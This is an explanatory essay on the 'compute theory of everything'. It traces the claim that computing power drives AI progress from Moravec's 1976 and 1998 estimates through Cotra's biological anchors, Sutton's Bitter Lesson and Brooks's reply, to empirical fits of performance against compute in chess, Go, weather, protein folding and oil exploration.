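# The "compute theory of everything" and the argument that the AI transition has barely begun

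## The two letters of December 2025 and the terms they use

The "compute theory of everything" is the view that growth in computing power, or "compute", explains most of the progress in artificial intelligence. It holds that new designs matter less than the amount of calculation a system can perform, and that the history of AI largely follows the history of its hardware. The idea is decades old, but the name spread after 30 December 2025, when two AI researchers, Samuel Albanie and Zhengdong Wang, each published a year-end letter defending the idea.

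Both men work for Google DeepMind. Albanie used to be an assistant professor and now works on "evals", or tests of what a model can do. Wang is a research engineer in London who writes a letter every year, a habit he took from Dan Wang, whose annual letters about China have many imitators. In *Reflections on 2025*, Albanie (2025) thanks "ZD" (Wang) for comments on a draft and criticism of its technical framing, and refers readers to Wang's writing for more on future hardware.

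Readers disagree about whether Albanie or Wang coined the phrase "compute theory of everything". *The Compute Theory of Everything*, from the investor's newsletter MBI Deep Dives, credits Albanie. Jackson Dahl, a podcast host who interviewed Wang, treats it as Wang's own, writing of "his 'compute theory of everything'" in *AI's Reluctant Believer*. Albanie does not claim to have coined it. He remarks that nobody adopts the theory merely "by hearing others discuss it", which suggests that the phrase was already circulating among colleagues. He credits the idea itself to the roboticist Hans Moravec, who published an essay on raw computing power in 1976, and to the computer scientist Rich Sutton, who restated the principle in his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson".

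Albanie expects the hardware due in the next few years to dwarf the computer clusters of 2025, and concludes that if Moravec was right, AI is not approaching a plateau. Wang concludes that we are still "wildly early". In a passage that the blog post *2025 letter by Zhengdong Wang* reproduces, he treats firms as information processors and suggests tracing the growth of information processing back 400 years, to the joint-stock corporation. According to Dahl, Wang thinks it would be stranger for AI progress to slow down than to continue.

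The claims about the past and the future need separate arguments. Someone could accept that compute produced nearly all of the progress so far and still expect fast growth to end soon, for example because chips, electricity or money run short. Someone could also think that compute explains only a modest share of past progress and still expect most of the change to lie ahead, because better methods will keep coming.

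### Compute and how to count it

Compute means the amount of calculation that goes into building or running an AI system, or the hardware capacity to do it. The basic unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP: one arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on decimal numbers. Engineers count the work of building a model in FLOP and rate the speed of a chip in FLOP per second. (The two look alike in print, and people often confuse them. One is like a distance and the other like a speed.)

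A language model consists mainly of a very long list of numbers, called parameters, which the computer combines with the input text to produce an output. Training sets those numbers. The computer feeds the model a stretch of text, measures how badly the model predicts each next word, adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Inference is each later use of the trained model, when the parameters stay fixed. The developer uses training compute once per model, but inference compute is needed every time the model runs.

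Models read text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. As a rule of thumb, an ordinary language model performs about two operations per parameter to process one token, one multiplication and one addition. Training takes about three times as many, or roughly six operations per parameter per token, because the computer must also work out how to adjust each parameter.

Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens of text requires about 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or six trillion trillion operations. A single chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations per second would need about 190 years. Ten thousand such chips would need about a week if they never sat idle. A reply of 1,000 tokens takes only about 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, so the compute used for training could generate some 30 billion replies. A service with a billion requests a day would reach that number in a month.

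Work on this scale is expensive. In Jane Street's talk *Building Machine Learning Systems for a Trillion Trillion Floating Point Operations*, the speaker recalls that in 2016 a billion-dollar valuation marked a startup as a great success. By 2024 a startup in this business had to raise a billion dollars just to begin, and most of the money went to the chipmaker Nvidia.

Because the quantities grow so quickly, researchers usually compare them by order of magnitude, or factor of ten. A thousandfold increase is three orders of magnitude. Charts of compute normally use a scale on which each factor of ten covers the same distance, so steady percentage growth appears as a straight line.

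The difference between training and inference matters for the theory because a model can improve through either. Wang's *2024 letter* describes a year in which new models "didn't seem to get much bigger" and yet improved a great deal. One source of improvement was what developers call reasoning, in which a model uses extra computation on a question before it answers and so answers better. OpenAI's o1 and o3 were his main examples. It is not obvious whether to credit this improvement to compute or to better methods. The models used more compute on each question, which fits the theory, but somebody first had to find a training method that made the extra compute worthwhile. Wang also noted that reasoning promised to use compute orders of magnitude more efficiently, and such gains are normally credited to better methods.

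### Two conversions

Before he accepted the theory, Albanie worked in computer vision, the branch of AI concerned with images, in the Visual Geometry Group at Oxford. He specialised in building inductive biases, which are assumptions that steer learning, into the architecture of a model. For instance, a designer might arrange a network so that it treats an object the same way in the left half of a picture as in the right, so that it doesn't have to learn this from examples. Albanie spent months on such designs. In early 2021 a simple system beat his approach, by his account because its makers had radically increased the compute for pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training. He spent an afternoon walking around a park in shock and came away convinced of the theory.

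He already knew the research on scale but had not found it persuasive enough to change what he worked on. He now thinks this is normal, and that engineers change their minds only when scale succeeds in a field they know "too well to be easily impressed". He reports that this happened to many senior engineers in 2025. Colleagues who had been publicly sceptical through 2023 and 2024 quietly began to use language models in their daily work, while still maintaining that the models could not do what they themselves did.

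Wang's story is about a project in which his team ran an agent, a program that takes actions, in a simulated world. A colleague planned a thousandfold increase in the agent's compute, the team carried it out, and the agent's behaviour changed beyond recognition. According to an online summary, *2025 Letter*, Wang at first suspected a bug, because the agent moved more smoothly than he could have controlled it himself. That detail deserves some caution because the summary is machine-made, dates Sutton's 2019 essay to the 1970s, and attributes the scaling to Wang instead of his colleague.

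The stories bear on slightly different questions. Albanie compared an approach rich in human design with a rival rich in compute, and the rival won. This is good evidence that his designs were unnecessary for the result, but weaker evidence that compute alone made the difference, since the rival system may also have had more or better data. He gives no figures for either system. Wang saw something closer to an experiment, in which the task stayed the same while compute rose a thousandfold. Even so, compute rarely increases that much by itself, because using it typically also requires a larger model, more experience for the agent to learn from, and a good deal of engineering to keep the system running.

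### Choosing a test and predicting the result

Wang advises people who doubt all this to choose a test they know very well, predict how the next models will do on it, and watch them beat the prediction. Knowing the test well lets people catch a model that gets the right answer by a shortcut. Dahl reports that Wang picked problems on which models could not cheat "in ways that I would know about", and did this for five years before he was convinced. Wang used to think that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a machine with the full range of human mental abilities) would not arrive in his lifetime, but he now thinks it will.

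This is better than reading about other people's tests, because a prediction made in advance is hard to revise after the fact and a specialist knows where the real difficulty in a problem lies. A well-calibrated forecaster should overestimate the models about as often as they underestimate them, so someone who underestimates them year after year is probably leaving something out. Wang was still underestimating them in 2024, when he wrote that models "blew past my already bullish predictions". The compute theory offers one possible explanation of what such forecasters leave out.

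But Wang's test measures how much models have improved and gives little evidence of why, because developers usually change the compute, data and training methods together from one model to the next. A sceptic who runs the test honestly may have to accept that progress is not slow, but can still believe that most of it came from better ideas.

Wang also discusses at length in his *2024 letter* what passing a test means. One of his examples is MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on subjects from medical procedure to moral philosophy. By 2024 the leading models were answering 80 to 90 percent of its questions correctly. Wang finds it hard to see how anyone who understood language could fail the exam, but he does not accept that passing it proves understanding. He recalls that researchers once thought a machine would need general intelligence to play chess well. When a machine did play well, they concluded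 that chess was a narrower test than they had supposed. Someone who sees a model beat a favourite test can therefore raise their opinion of the model or lower their opinion of the test, and they cannot decide between the two from the result alone.

The main problem with the two conversion stories is selection. A team that used a thousand times more compute and got a mediocre agent would have little reason to describe it in a year-end letter, so readers mostly hear about the cases where scale worked. They cannot work out a success rate from these stories without knowing how many attempts failed. Both writers also work at Google DeepMind, which builds its products on scale, so they have a professional stake in the theory and colleagues who already believe it. However, they see large experiments that outsiders do not, which is a reason to give their views more weight. Wang commented on Albanie's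 draft, so the two letters should count as somewhat less than two independent pieces of evidence.

More importantly, the stories fit a moderate version of the theory about as well as a strong one. If compute accounted for a third of all progress in AI, a field this large would still produce plenty of researchers whose careful designs lost to a bigger system, and plenty of agents that improved dramatically with more compute. We would hear much the same stories if compute accounted for nine tenths. The stories are therefore strong evidence against the view that compute hardly matters, but almost no evidence of how much of the progress it explains.

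### Four strengths of the claim

People who say they accept the compute theory can mean quite different things by it. In order of increasing ambition, they may mean that:

- **Compute is necessary.** Below some amount of compute, no method that anyone has found will reach a given level of ability.
- **Methods that can use more compute win.** As hardware improves, general methods that keep getting better with more compute overtake methods that rely on human knowledge of the problem.
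- **Compute predicts results.** Given a family of methods, the amount of compute that goes into a model tells you fairly accurately how well it will perform.
- **Compute accounts for most of the progress made.** If one divides the improvement in AI over some period among its causes, growth in compute gets the largest share.

Someone can accept one of these claims without accepting the next. Electricity is also necessary for AI, but nobody says it explains AI's progress. The claim about winning methods compares approaches, and it could be true even if nobody could forecast how much a given increase in compute would improve results.

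The easiest distinction to miss is between how well compute predicts performance and how much of the improvement it accounts for. Suppose that over some period the compute in the best models grew a hundredfold, while better methods cut the compute needed for any given result by a factor of a hundred. Compute might predict performance almost perfectly among models that use the same methods, yet it would account for only half of the overall gain, or two of the four orders of magnitude.

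Albanie's defeat in computer vision is most relevant to the claim about winning methods. Wang's agent shows that more compute can transform a system's performance on a fixed task, but a single jump, however large, does not establish a formula for prediction. Testing the claim about share requires estimating how well older methods would have done with today's compute, and how well today's methods would have done with less.

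## Moravec's argument that machines lacked computing power

Hans Moravec argued for the weakest form of the compute theory, that compute is necessary, while working on computer vision at Stanford. In *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence* (1976), he argued that the computers in AI laboratories were about a million times too slow, and that this explained much of the field's disappointing progress.

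Moravec began his argument with animals. Vertebrates and molluscs descend from a hydra-like ancestor that had only a simple net of nerves, yet both branches produced intelligent species. In one film he describes, an octopus tries for a long while to reach a lobster in a corked bowl before pulling out the cork. Among the vertebrates, birds beat most mammals on some learning tests, using brain regions that mammals lack. He reasoned that if intelligence evolved several times by separate routes, it cannot depend on one delicate design, and engineers should be able to build it too. By his figures, the animals closest to humans in intelligence all have about a hundred billion neurons, while a bee has about a million.

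The same figures suggest a limit to the argument. Moravec put killer whales' brains at seven times the size of ours, and he was willing to conclude that humans are probably not the most intelligent individuals on the planet. His adviser John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, thought humans probably are, in his *Comments on "The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence"* (1976). If McCarthy was right, a bigger brain does not guarantee more intelligence, and the animal evidence supports only the claim that intelligence requires a brain of some minimum size.

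### The optic nerve, the PDP-10 and powered flight

To estimate the shortage, Moravec compared human vision with the PDP-10, a computer that many AI laboratories used. The optic nerve has about a million fibres, so he treated each image as a million points. From the thickness of the visual cortex, he guessed that the brain applies about a thousand simple operations, such as picking out edges, to each point. The eye handles about ten images a second, which gives 10¹⁰ point operations per second. A PDP-10 took 160 seconds to apply one such operation to a million points, or about 6,000 point operations per second.

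The gap in computing power is a factor of 1.6 million. Moravec reduced this to 100,000 because a computer doesn't need to apply every operation to every part of a picture. For the whole brain, he counted how often 40 billion neurons could switch on or off, and again got a gap of about a million.

Moravec compared the situation with early aviation. Flight is extremely hard without a good ratio of power to weight, but "with enough power anything will fly". His point in the essay is more about the order of work, though Albanie and others quote this line as if power could replace design. Engineers learn aerodynamics fastest once they have some bad aeroplanes to experiment with. Similarly, researchers with faster computers could try competing programs that had been impractical and learn from the results. On this view, compute helps people find better methods as well as run the ones they already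 have.

McCarthy doubted most of Moravec's argument. He thought that the ideas of the time might fail even with a billion times the computing power, and that existing computers might reach human-level intelligence if somebody programmed them well enough. He allowed, however, that the shortest path might include Moravec's millionfold increase. Moravec had also stated that brute-force solutions to most AI problems were already known, which McCarthy called "simply false".

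McCarthy's best objection was that a slow computer can do whatever a fast one can, given enough time and memory. By Moravec's numbers, a PDP-10 could fully process one image in 160,000 seconds, or about two days, and Moravec had already used several times that much computer time. If brute force could solve vision, he should have been able to show it on a single picture.

This was a strong reply in 1976, but it doesn't work against the methods that eventually succeeded, because they need far more computation to train than to run. Even if the 100-billion-parameter model from the earlier example fitted into the PDP-10's memory of about one megabyte, a machine performing a million operations per second would need a little over two days to process each token, which a patient researcher could just about tolerate. Training the model on the same machine would take about 190 billion years. Some other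 method might still produce intelligence on a PDP-10, but nobody has found one in fifty years.

### Thirty years at 1 MIPS

Moravec expected that within about ten years, a million dollars would buy computing power equal to a human brain. Computing did get much cheaper, but *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) explains that AI researchers did not get much faster machines. Computers in general became about a hundred thousand times more powerful between 1960 and 1990, yet the typical AI program still ran at about 1 MIPS, or one million instructions (basic program steps) per second.

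The computing power available to each AI program stayed at about 1 MIPS through the 1980s, mostly because of money. Laboratories in the 1960s could spend a few million dollars on a computer. Funding fell in the 1970s, and when it recovered somewhat in the 1980s, more research groups were sharing it. As hardware improved, laboratories therefore bought cheaper machines instead of more powerful ones. A machine of about 1 MIPS cost $100,000 in the early 1980s, $10,000 by the middle of the decade and $1,000 by 1990. From then on, the power available to each program doubled every year, reaching 500 MIPS by 1998, and programs began to read print, recognise speech and steer vehicles across the country.

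Moravec's examples suggest that particular skills require a minimum amount of computing power. In robot vision, 1 MIPS was enough to follow a white line, while following a road took about 100. Programs that read printed text at 10 MIPS relied on hand-built detectors for the parts of letters. Past 100 MIPS, programs could learn unusual typefaces from examples.

In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) asked whose computer was supposed to determine the pace of progress. If it was the typical researcher's, the field could speed up by dismissing most of its researchers and buying supercomputers for the rest. Moravec answered with a toy model in which 1,000 researchers reach human-level AI in 20 years. If only ten researchers shared the same budget, they would have the hardware by year 14, but he doubted that ten people could do enough trial and error by then.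 He conceded that something other than computing power would become the bottleneck in extreme cases, and maintained only that computing power was the "pacing factor" under the conditions of the time.

Some researchers had access to faster machines before these became widely available in the 1990s, but the results were often disappointing. In 1992 Moravec tried about half a dozen ways of running his robot program on a Connection Machine with 4,096 processors. The processors spent so long exchanging data that he never got more than about 40 MIPS from the machine, while his desktop computer already gave him 20.

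Hanson also suspected selection bias in Moravec's successes, which came from fields such as vision and speech. Many researchers had avoided those fields because they thought they needed faster computers, and had instead chosen problems that seemed to need more knowledge, where faster hardware might not help. Moravec replied that most human intelligence is unconscious and needs both enormous computation and enormous knowledge. His position looks stronger now than it did in 1998, because language models extract from text much of the knowledge that researchers once planned to enter by hand. But the models need text as well as compute, so Hanson was right that hardware was not the only input.

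### From the retina to the whole brain

The 1998 essay also replaced the rough comparison of 1976 with a more careful one. The retina detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes

10⁶ points × 10 images per second × 100 instructions = 10⁹ instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS.

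Moravec put the brain's volume at about 100,000 times the retina's, and so estimated the whole brain's computing power at 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions per second. He checked this estimate against the chess computer Deep Blue, which he rated at 3 million MIPS, about a thirtieth of his figure for the brain. He found it plausible that Garry Kasparov could use his brain for chess at one-thirtieth efficiency. The check is weak because Moravec offered no independent evidence for that efficiency.

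The estimate depends heavily on what one counts. Anders Sandberg, in the same peer commentary, pointed out that the brain has only 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina. Scaling by neurons would make the total 10 to 100 times smaller than Moravec's, although Sandberg wrote that Moravec's estimate might therefore be too small. Sandberg also counted signals between columns of neurons in the cortex and got 10 billion MIPS, a hundred times more than Moravec. Moravec objected that a brain might do a great deal of switching to produce a modest result, and that only the result matters.

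Moravec also raised his own estimate over time. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (Moravec, 2004), he recalls putting it at 10¹² operations per second in the 1970s, 10¹³ in the 1980s and 10¹⁴ in the 1990s. The last increase came from scaling by volume instead of by number of neurons.

Joseph Carlsmith of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy made the most thorough later estimate, for which he consulted more than 30 experts. In *How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain* (2020), he gave most weight to a method that counts signals between neurons. The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections between neurons, and he thought each neuron probably fires 0.1 to 1 times a second, so 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals pass through synapses each second. At 1 to 100 FLOP per signal, that comes to 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. He thought 10¹⁵ was more likely than not to be enough to match the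 brain's abilities, given the right software, and put the chance that they require more than 10²¹ below 10 percent.

Moravec's figure of 10¹⁴ falls inside Carlsmith's main range, but that range spans a factor of 10,000, so almost any reasonable guess would too. Carlsmith also criticised the retina calculation directly. The retina does more than detect edges and motion. For instance, it can anticipate movement and signal when something expected fails to appear. Neural networks that predict the retina's output use perhaps 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, at least 10,000 times Moravec's estimate for the retina, although these networks may be very inefficient.

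All these figures estimate how much computing power would probably be enough. Carlsmith compares such estimates to counting the bricks in an old bridge, which shows how many bricks are enough to build one but not the minimum needed. The weak form of the compute theory requires a figure for the minimum computing power, and studies of the brain do not provide one.

### The hardware of the 2020s

Moravec predicted that home computers costing about $1,000 would reach 100 million MIPS before 2030. The philosopher Nick Bostrom reasoned similarly in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), comparing several estimates of the brain's processing power and arguing that superhuman AI would arrive in the first third of the 21st century.

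Moravec's forecast of computing speed was impressively close for one made more than two decades ahead. In 2020, Carlsmith priced Nvidia's V100, a data-centre chip, at about $10,000 for up to 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, which matched the forecast speed at ten times the forecast price. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card for home computers, went on sale in 2022 for $1,599 with a peak speed of about 8 × 10¹³ FLOP per second. These comparisons make the forecast look slightly better than it was, because graphics chips reach their peak speed only when they do the same arithmetic on large batches of numbers, while Moravec's MIPS described general-purpose computers.

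Moravec thought that a computer would need 100 million megabytes to match the brain's memory, or about one byte for each synapse. A $1,000 computer in the 2020s typically has 16 or 32 gigabytes, several thousand times less. Carlsmith's estimates don't account for this shortfall because they assume that memory and communication are adequate.

Moravec also predicted the rough order in which machines would acquire human skills. He pictured human abilities as a landscape, with computing power as water rising over it. Arithmetic and rote memory lay in the lowlands, theorem proving and chess in the foothills, and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the peaks. By 1998 the water had reached the foothills, and he expected it to cover the peaks within another half century.

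Machines did not acquire the skills in that order. By the mid-2020s chatbots could hold a fluent conversation on almost any subject, although Moravec had expected social interaction to be among the last skills machines would master. He had expected theorem proving to come earlier, and a program did settle a sixty-year-old conjecture in 1996, but mathematicians went on doing nearly all research mathematics themselves for another quarter of a century. He was right that manual skill would come late. The record is mixed probably because people had written an enormous amount of text for models to learn from, but had recorded far less about how hands move. The computation a skill requires is therefore a poor guide to when machines will acquire it, unless one also knows what data exist.

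### From running a brain to training one

A computer as powerful as a brain is useless without the right software, which in modern AI comes from training. Carlsmith's full report, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), gives the example of an image classifier that uses about 10¹⁰ FLOP to label a picture but took about 10¹⁹ to train, a billion times as much. Moravec partly anticipated this. He expected manufacturers to train robots on supercomputers perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as the robots' own computers, and then copy the results.

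Carlsmith's colleague Ajeya Cotra focused her 2020 draft report on when someone could afford to train a "transformative" model, meaning one whose copies would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. According to a guide to the report by the research group Epoch AI, she estimated how much compute this training would take with 2020 methods, using several comparisons with biology that she called biological anchors.

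| Anchor | Basis of the estimate | Median training FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Computation by one brain from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | Brain-like processing power, feedback within seconds or minutes | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | Brain-like processing power, one parameter per byte of the human genome | 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Feedback within minutes or days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
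| Neural network, long horizon | Feedback within days or decades | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | Computation by all nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

Cotra assigned the remaining 10 percent to the possibility that all of these are much too low. The "horizon" is roughly how much experience a model needs before anyone can tell whether a change has improved it. A quick game can show the effect of adjusting a chess program, but the effect of adjusting a program that runs companies may take years to appear, so testing each change takes far more compute.

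The lifetime anchor shows how much judgement went into the numbers. A brain running at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for 32 years, or about a billion seconds, performs roughly 10²⁴ operations. Cotra's median was 10,000 times higher, partly because engineers' designs are usually less efficient than nature's. Her caution was justified. Google's language model PaLM used about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 2022, more than the unadjusted count for a human lifetime, and it did not transform the economy. (A newborn brain also starts with a structure that evolution has already shaped, which the lifetime count leaves out.)

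Cotra then estimated when developers could afford the required compute. She assumed that the price of computation would halve about every two and a half years, that better methods would halve the compute needed every two to three years, and that spending would keep growing, up to 1 percent of the largest economy's output. She arrived at a 10 percent chance of transformative AI by 2031 and a 50 percent chance by 2052.

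### How the forecast has fared

The date soon began to look too late. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) raised her probability to 35 percent by 2036 and 60 percent by 2050, partly because progress had been surprisingly fast. Early in 2026, she wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that her software engineering forecasts from that January already seemed much too conservative.

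Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a retrospective from early 2026, attributes the error mainly to underestimated algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that reach the same result with less compute. Cotra's assumptions implied that effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by these efficiency gains, would grow 3.6-fold a year. According to later data, it grew 10.7-fold a year. Methods had improved about threefold a year rather than the 30 percent Cotra assumed, which accounts for roughly three quarters of the shortfall on a logarithmic scale. Cotra had relied largely on a study of image classifiers, in which the compute needed for a fixed result halved every 16 months, and had assumed slower progress for harder tasks. Even the study's unadjusted rate, about 1.7-fold a year, would have been much too low.

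Cotra predicted the growth of spending and the price of chips fairly well, and her main error was in how fast people would find better methods. This makes it awkward to use biological anchors as evidence for a strong compute theory. A later version of her model, with newer growth rates, gives a date of about 2030 for transformative AI. Many forecasters now expect a similar date, but the model was corrected with hindsight, and nobody has yet confirmed how much compute a transformative model needs.

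Other critics rejected the comparison with brains altogether. Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, called it a trick that never works, and began with Moravec, who he said had forecast strong AI by about 2010. (Moravec recalls that in the 1980s he expected a $10,000 computer to match the brain by 2020 or 2030.) Yudkowsky expected a new kind of method to make such calculations irrelevant. Astral Codex Ten argues that no shift that large had occurred by early 2026, and that forecasters now expect AGI sooner than Cotra did because existing methods have improved quickly.

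A reader's comment on *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* suggests that a machine might match human performance with less processing power than a brain has. An animal cannot easily double its experience, because that would require a longer life or faster senses, so evolution may have favoured large brains that learn quickly from little data. Developers can instead give a smaller model far more data. Some forecasters have since based their estimates on direct measurements of AI models rather than on the brain. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) describes the AI Futures Project's original model, which estimates the compute needed for an automated programmer from the length of the coding tasks that AI models can already complete.

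Bill Benzon (2026) raises a modern version of McCarthy's 1976 objection in *The compute theory of everything*, a blog post replying to Albanie. He accepts that AI needs enough compute but denies that compute is sufficient. He argues that language models are a limited design and that making them bigger will not solve every problem. He draws on 1975 work by Miriam Yevick, who distinguished parallel processing from step-by-step processing with symbols. The first suits pattern recognition and the second suits logic. Benzon thinks many real problems need both. One of his examples is the game-playing program AlphaZero, in which a neural network evaluates positions while a conventional search explores possible moves.

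Benzon agrees that compute is necessary, so his objection does not contradict the weak form of the theory. It would count against stronger forms if larger language models kept failing at problems that a mixed design could solve, but he does not name a task on which they should fail. He also says that language models do well at mathematics and programming when they write out their steps, because a neural network is then working through a problem made of symbols. That suggests a model can learn some of the symbolic half through training. He and Albanie mainly disagree about how much of the rest designers will have to build in by hand.

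## Sutton's bitter lesson and what computing power did in five fields

Even if AI needs a great deal of computing power, researchers still have to choose how to use it. The best-known argument about that choice is *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) by Rich Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. Sutton argued that general methods able to use more computation are "ultimately the most effective, and by a large margin". He contrasted these with methods that rely on human knowledge of one field, such as filling a chess program with rules written by strong players.

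Sutton argues that the cost of computation falls exponentially, but researchers tend to work as if they will always have the computer they have now. On a fixed computer, adding human knowledge is one of the few ways to improve a program. It helps at first, and the researcher enjoys doing it. But over a period only slightly longer than a typical project, far more computation becomes available. The hand-built knowledge has made the program too complicated to benefit from the extra computation, so the program's progress levels off and a simpler method overtakes it.

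Sutton named search and learning as two methods that seem to keep improving with more computation. Search means examining many possibilities, such as sequences of moves, and picking the best. Learning means adjusting a program in response to data or experience.

Sutton does not claim that compute alone is enough. A program that consists of a fixed list of rules gains nothing from a computer a thousand times faster, so somebody has to invent a method that can use the extra compute. His claim is also about the long run. Albanie paraphrases it as search and learning beating hand-engineered cleverness "every time", but Sutton accepts that methods built on human knowledge usually do better in the short term.

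### Sutton's four cases

Early chess programs tried to imitate how people think about chess. Hsu (1999), in *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips*, credits Chess 4.5, a program of the late 1970s, with first showing that raw speed might work better. Hsu helped design Deep Blue, which examined 200 million positions per second and beat Garry Kasparov, the world champion, in 1997. Sutton recalls that most computer-chess researchers were dismayed, and objected that brute-force search was not a general strategy and that people don't play that way.

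Go followed about 20 years later. Researchers had put enormous effort into using knowledge of the game to avoid search, and Sutton thinks this effort proved irrelevant or worse once programs combined large-scale search with learning from games against themselves. In a 1970s speech recognition competition sponsored by DARPA, the American defence research agency, some entrants used knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. They lost to statistical methods that did much more computation, and neural networks later took the same approach further. In computer vision, neural networks that learn their own features have replaced programs that researchers wrote to look for edges or simple solid shapes.

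Sutton's cases fit the pattern, though human knowledge played a larger part in some of them than a short summary suggests. Deep Blue ran on 480 chips that IBM had designed for chess, and a grandmaster, Joel Benjamin, helped improve how it evaluated positions. The cases also have the same selection problem as the two conversion stories, since Sutton doesn't discuss general methods that used a lot of computation and failed.

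### Brooks's reply

About a week later, the roboticist Rodney Brooks replied in *A Better Lesson* that the successes Sutton cites still relied on human ingenuity, but had moved it elsewhere. His main example was the convolutional network, then the standard design for labelling images. Its designers built in the fact that an object can appear anywhere in a picture by having the network apply the same small filter at every position. Brooks thought that making a network learn this would take many orders of magnitude more computation.

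Brooks also noted that people choose a network's structure and training procedure, and assemble and label its training images. If a network misreads a stop sign with tape on it because it can't identify colours consistently, engineers can build that ability in or collect millions more labelled pictures. Brooks counts both as adding knowledge. He objected too that training was becoming too expensive for university departments, and that the computers in a self-driving car drew about 2,500 watts, while a brain runs on 20. He would count everything a solution requires, including human ingenuity.

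Later results mostly supported Sutton on convolution. From 2020, vision transformers, which have much less built-in structure for images, matched or beat convolutional networks when developers trained them on enough pictures. People designed the transformer too, but it is a general design that also works on text and sound, and Sutton does not object to that kind of ingenuity. Brooks was right about the cost of training, and his point about data has become more important because the most successful AI systems of the 2020s learn from vast amounts of human writing.

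### Whether language models follow the lesson

Sutton is unsure about large language models, which many people regard as the lesson's greatest success. In *Richard Sutton*, an interview that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published in September 2025, he agrees that the models use massive computation, but says they also build in a great deal of human knowledge and may run out of text to learn from. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them. Such a system would have a goal, try things and adjust to the results. In Sutton's view, a language model mainly learns what a person would say and does not learn from what happens after it responds.

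In *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, Patel replies that the two kinds of learning complement each other. He points to two Go programs from Google DeepMind. AlphaGo began by studying human games, while AlphaZero learned only by playing itself. AlphaZero was better, but both were superhuman. Developers have also used reinforcement learning to train language models to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Patel thinks they could not have done so from scratch. A model that has read no mathematics would almost never reach a correct answer, and so would rarely receive a reward to learn from.

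Patel has the stronger argument about present systems. Sutton had already granted that researchers can start from human knowledge and add scalable methods later. He worries that those who start this way get locked into relying on human knowledge, though he admits he is speculating about why.

The exchange also shows how hard the lesson is to refute. The makers of language models will count their continued success as a win for general methods and more compute, while Sutton says that if something else replaces them, it will be another instance of the bitter lesson. To test the claim, someone would have to specify in advance which approach counts as relying on human knowledge and over what period the other has to win. Sutton claims less for the lesson than some of his followers do. He told Patel that it is an observation about 70 years of history and need not hold for the next 70.

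### Measuring the effect of computing power

Sutton's essay contains no measurements. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) provides some for chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and oil exploration. Economists usually measure computing by what firms spend on it, which hides most of the growth because a dollar buys exponentially more calculation over time. Thompson and his colleagues counted operations instead: positions examined per second in chess, FLOP per second in Go, weather and oil, and the total calculation behind each protein model.

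For each field they plotted performance against the logarithm of computing power and fitted a straight line.

| Field | Measure of performance | Change per tenfold increase in compute | Data points | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Elo rating | +242 points | 31 | 88% |
| Go | Elo rating | +246 points | 104 | 49% |
| Weather, 3 days ahead | Temperature error | −0.33°F | 22 | 94% |
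| Weather, 7 days ahead | Temperature error | −0.30°F | 18 | 73% |
| Protein folding | Match to the real structure, 0 to 100 | +6.7 points | 5 | 87% |
| Oil exploration (BP) | Success rate of exploratory offshore wells | +43 percentage points | 33 | 85% |

The difference between two players' Elo ratings predicts their results against each other. A player rated 242 points above an opponent should score about 80 percent of the available points.

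The last column gives R², the fraction of the variation in the systems' performance that the fitted line accounts for. An R² of 88 percent for chess means that someone who knew only how fast a program ran could predict its rating fairly well.

The data are much better for weather than for proteins. The weather figures come from decades of records at NOAA, the American weather agency, whose average error in forecasting temperatures three days ahead fell from 5.8°F in 1972 to 3.0°F in 2017. For proteins, the researchers went through about 200 papers and found usable compute figures for only five systems. One was the first version of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's protein program, whose compute they estimated by multiplying another program's by four.

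The researchers had planned to study four oil companies but used only BP, because ExxonMobil and Total had too few data points and Chevron's success rate jumped implausibly between 0 and 100 percent. BP's 85 percent also applies only to the variation left after they removed the long-term trend, which they did because drilling gets harder as companies use up the easy sites.

### Why steady gains need exponential growth

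The study's second finding is that equal gains in performance require multiplying computing power by the same factor each time. In chess, 242 points per tenfold increase is about 73 points per doubling. A program that examines a million positions per second gains 73 points when it reaches two million. The next million adds 43 points, the one after that adds 30, and going from ten million to eleven million adds 10. Each further gain of 73 points requires another doubling, to four million, then eight million, then sixteen million.

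This follows from how chess programs search. Suppose each player always has ten possible moves. Looking four moves ahead, counting both players' moves, means evaluating 10,000 positions, and looking six ahead means evaluating a million. Each further move multiplies the work by ten, though it improves the program's play by only a modest amount. (Good programs skip most of the unpromising moves. That makes the multiplier smaller, but it is still a multiplier.)

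Weather models have a similar problem. They divide the atmosphere into blocks, and halving each block's length, width and height produces eight times as many. NOAA's error falls by a third of a degree with each tenfold increase in compute, so reducing it by one more degree would take about a thousand times more compute.

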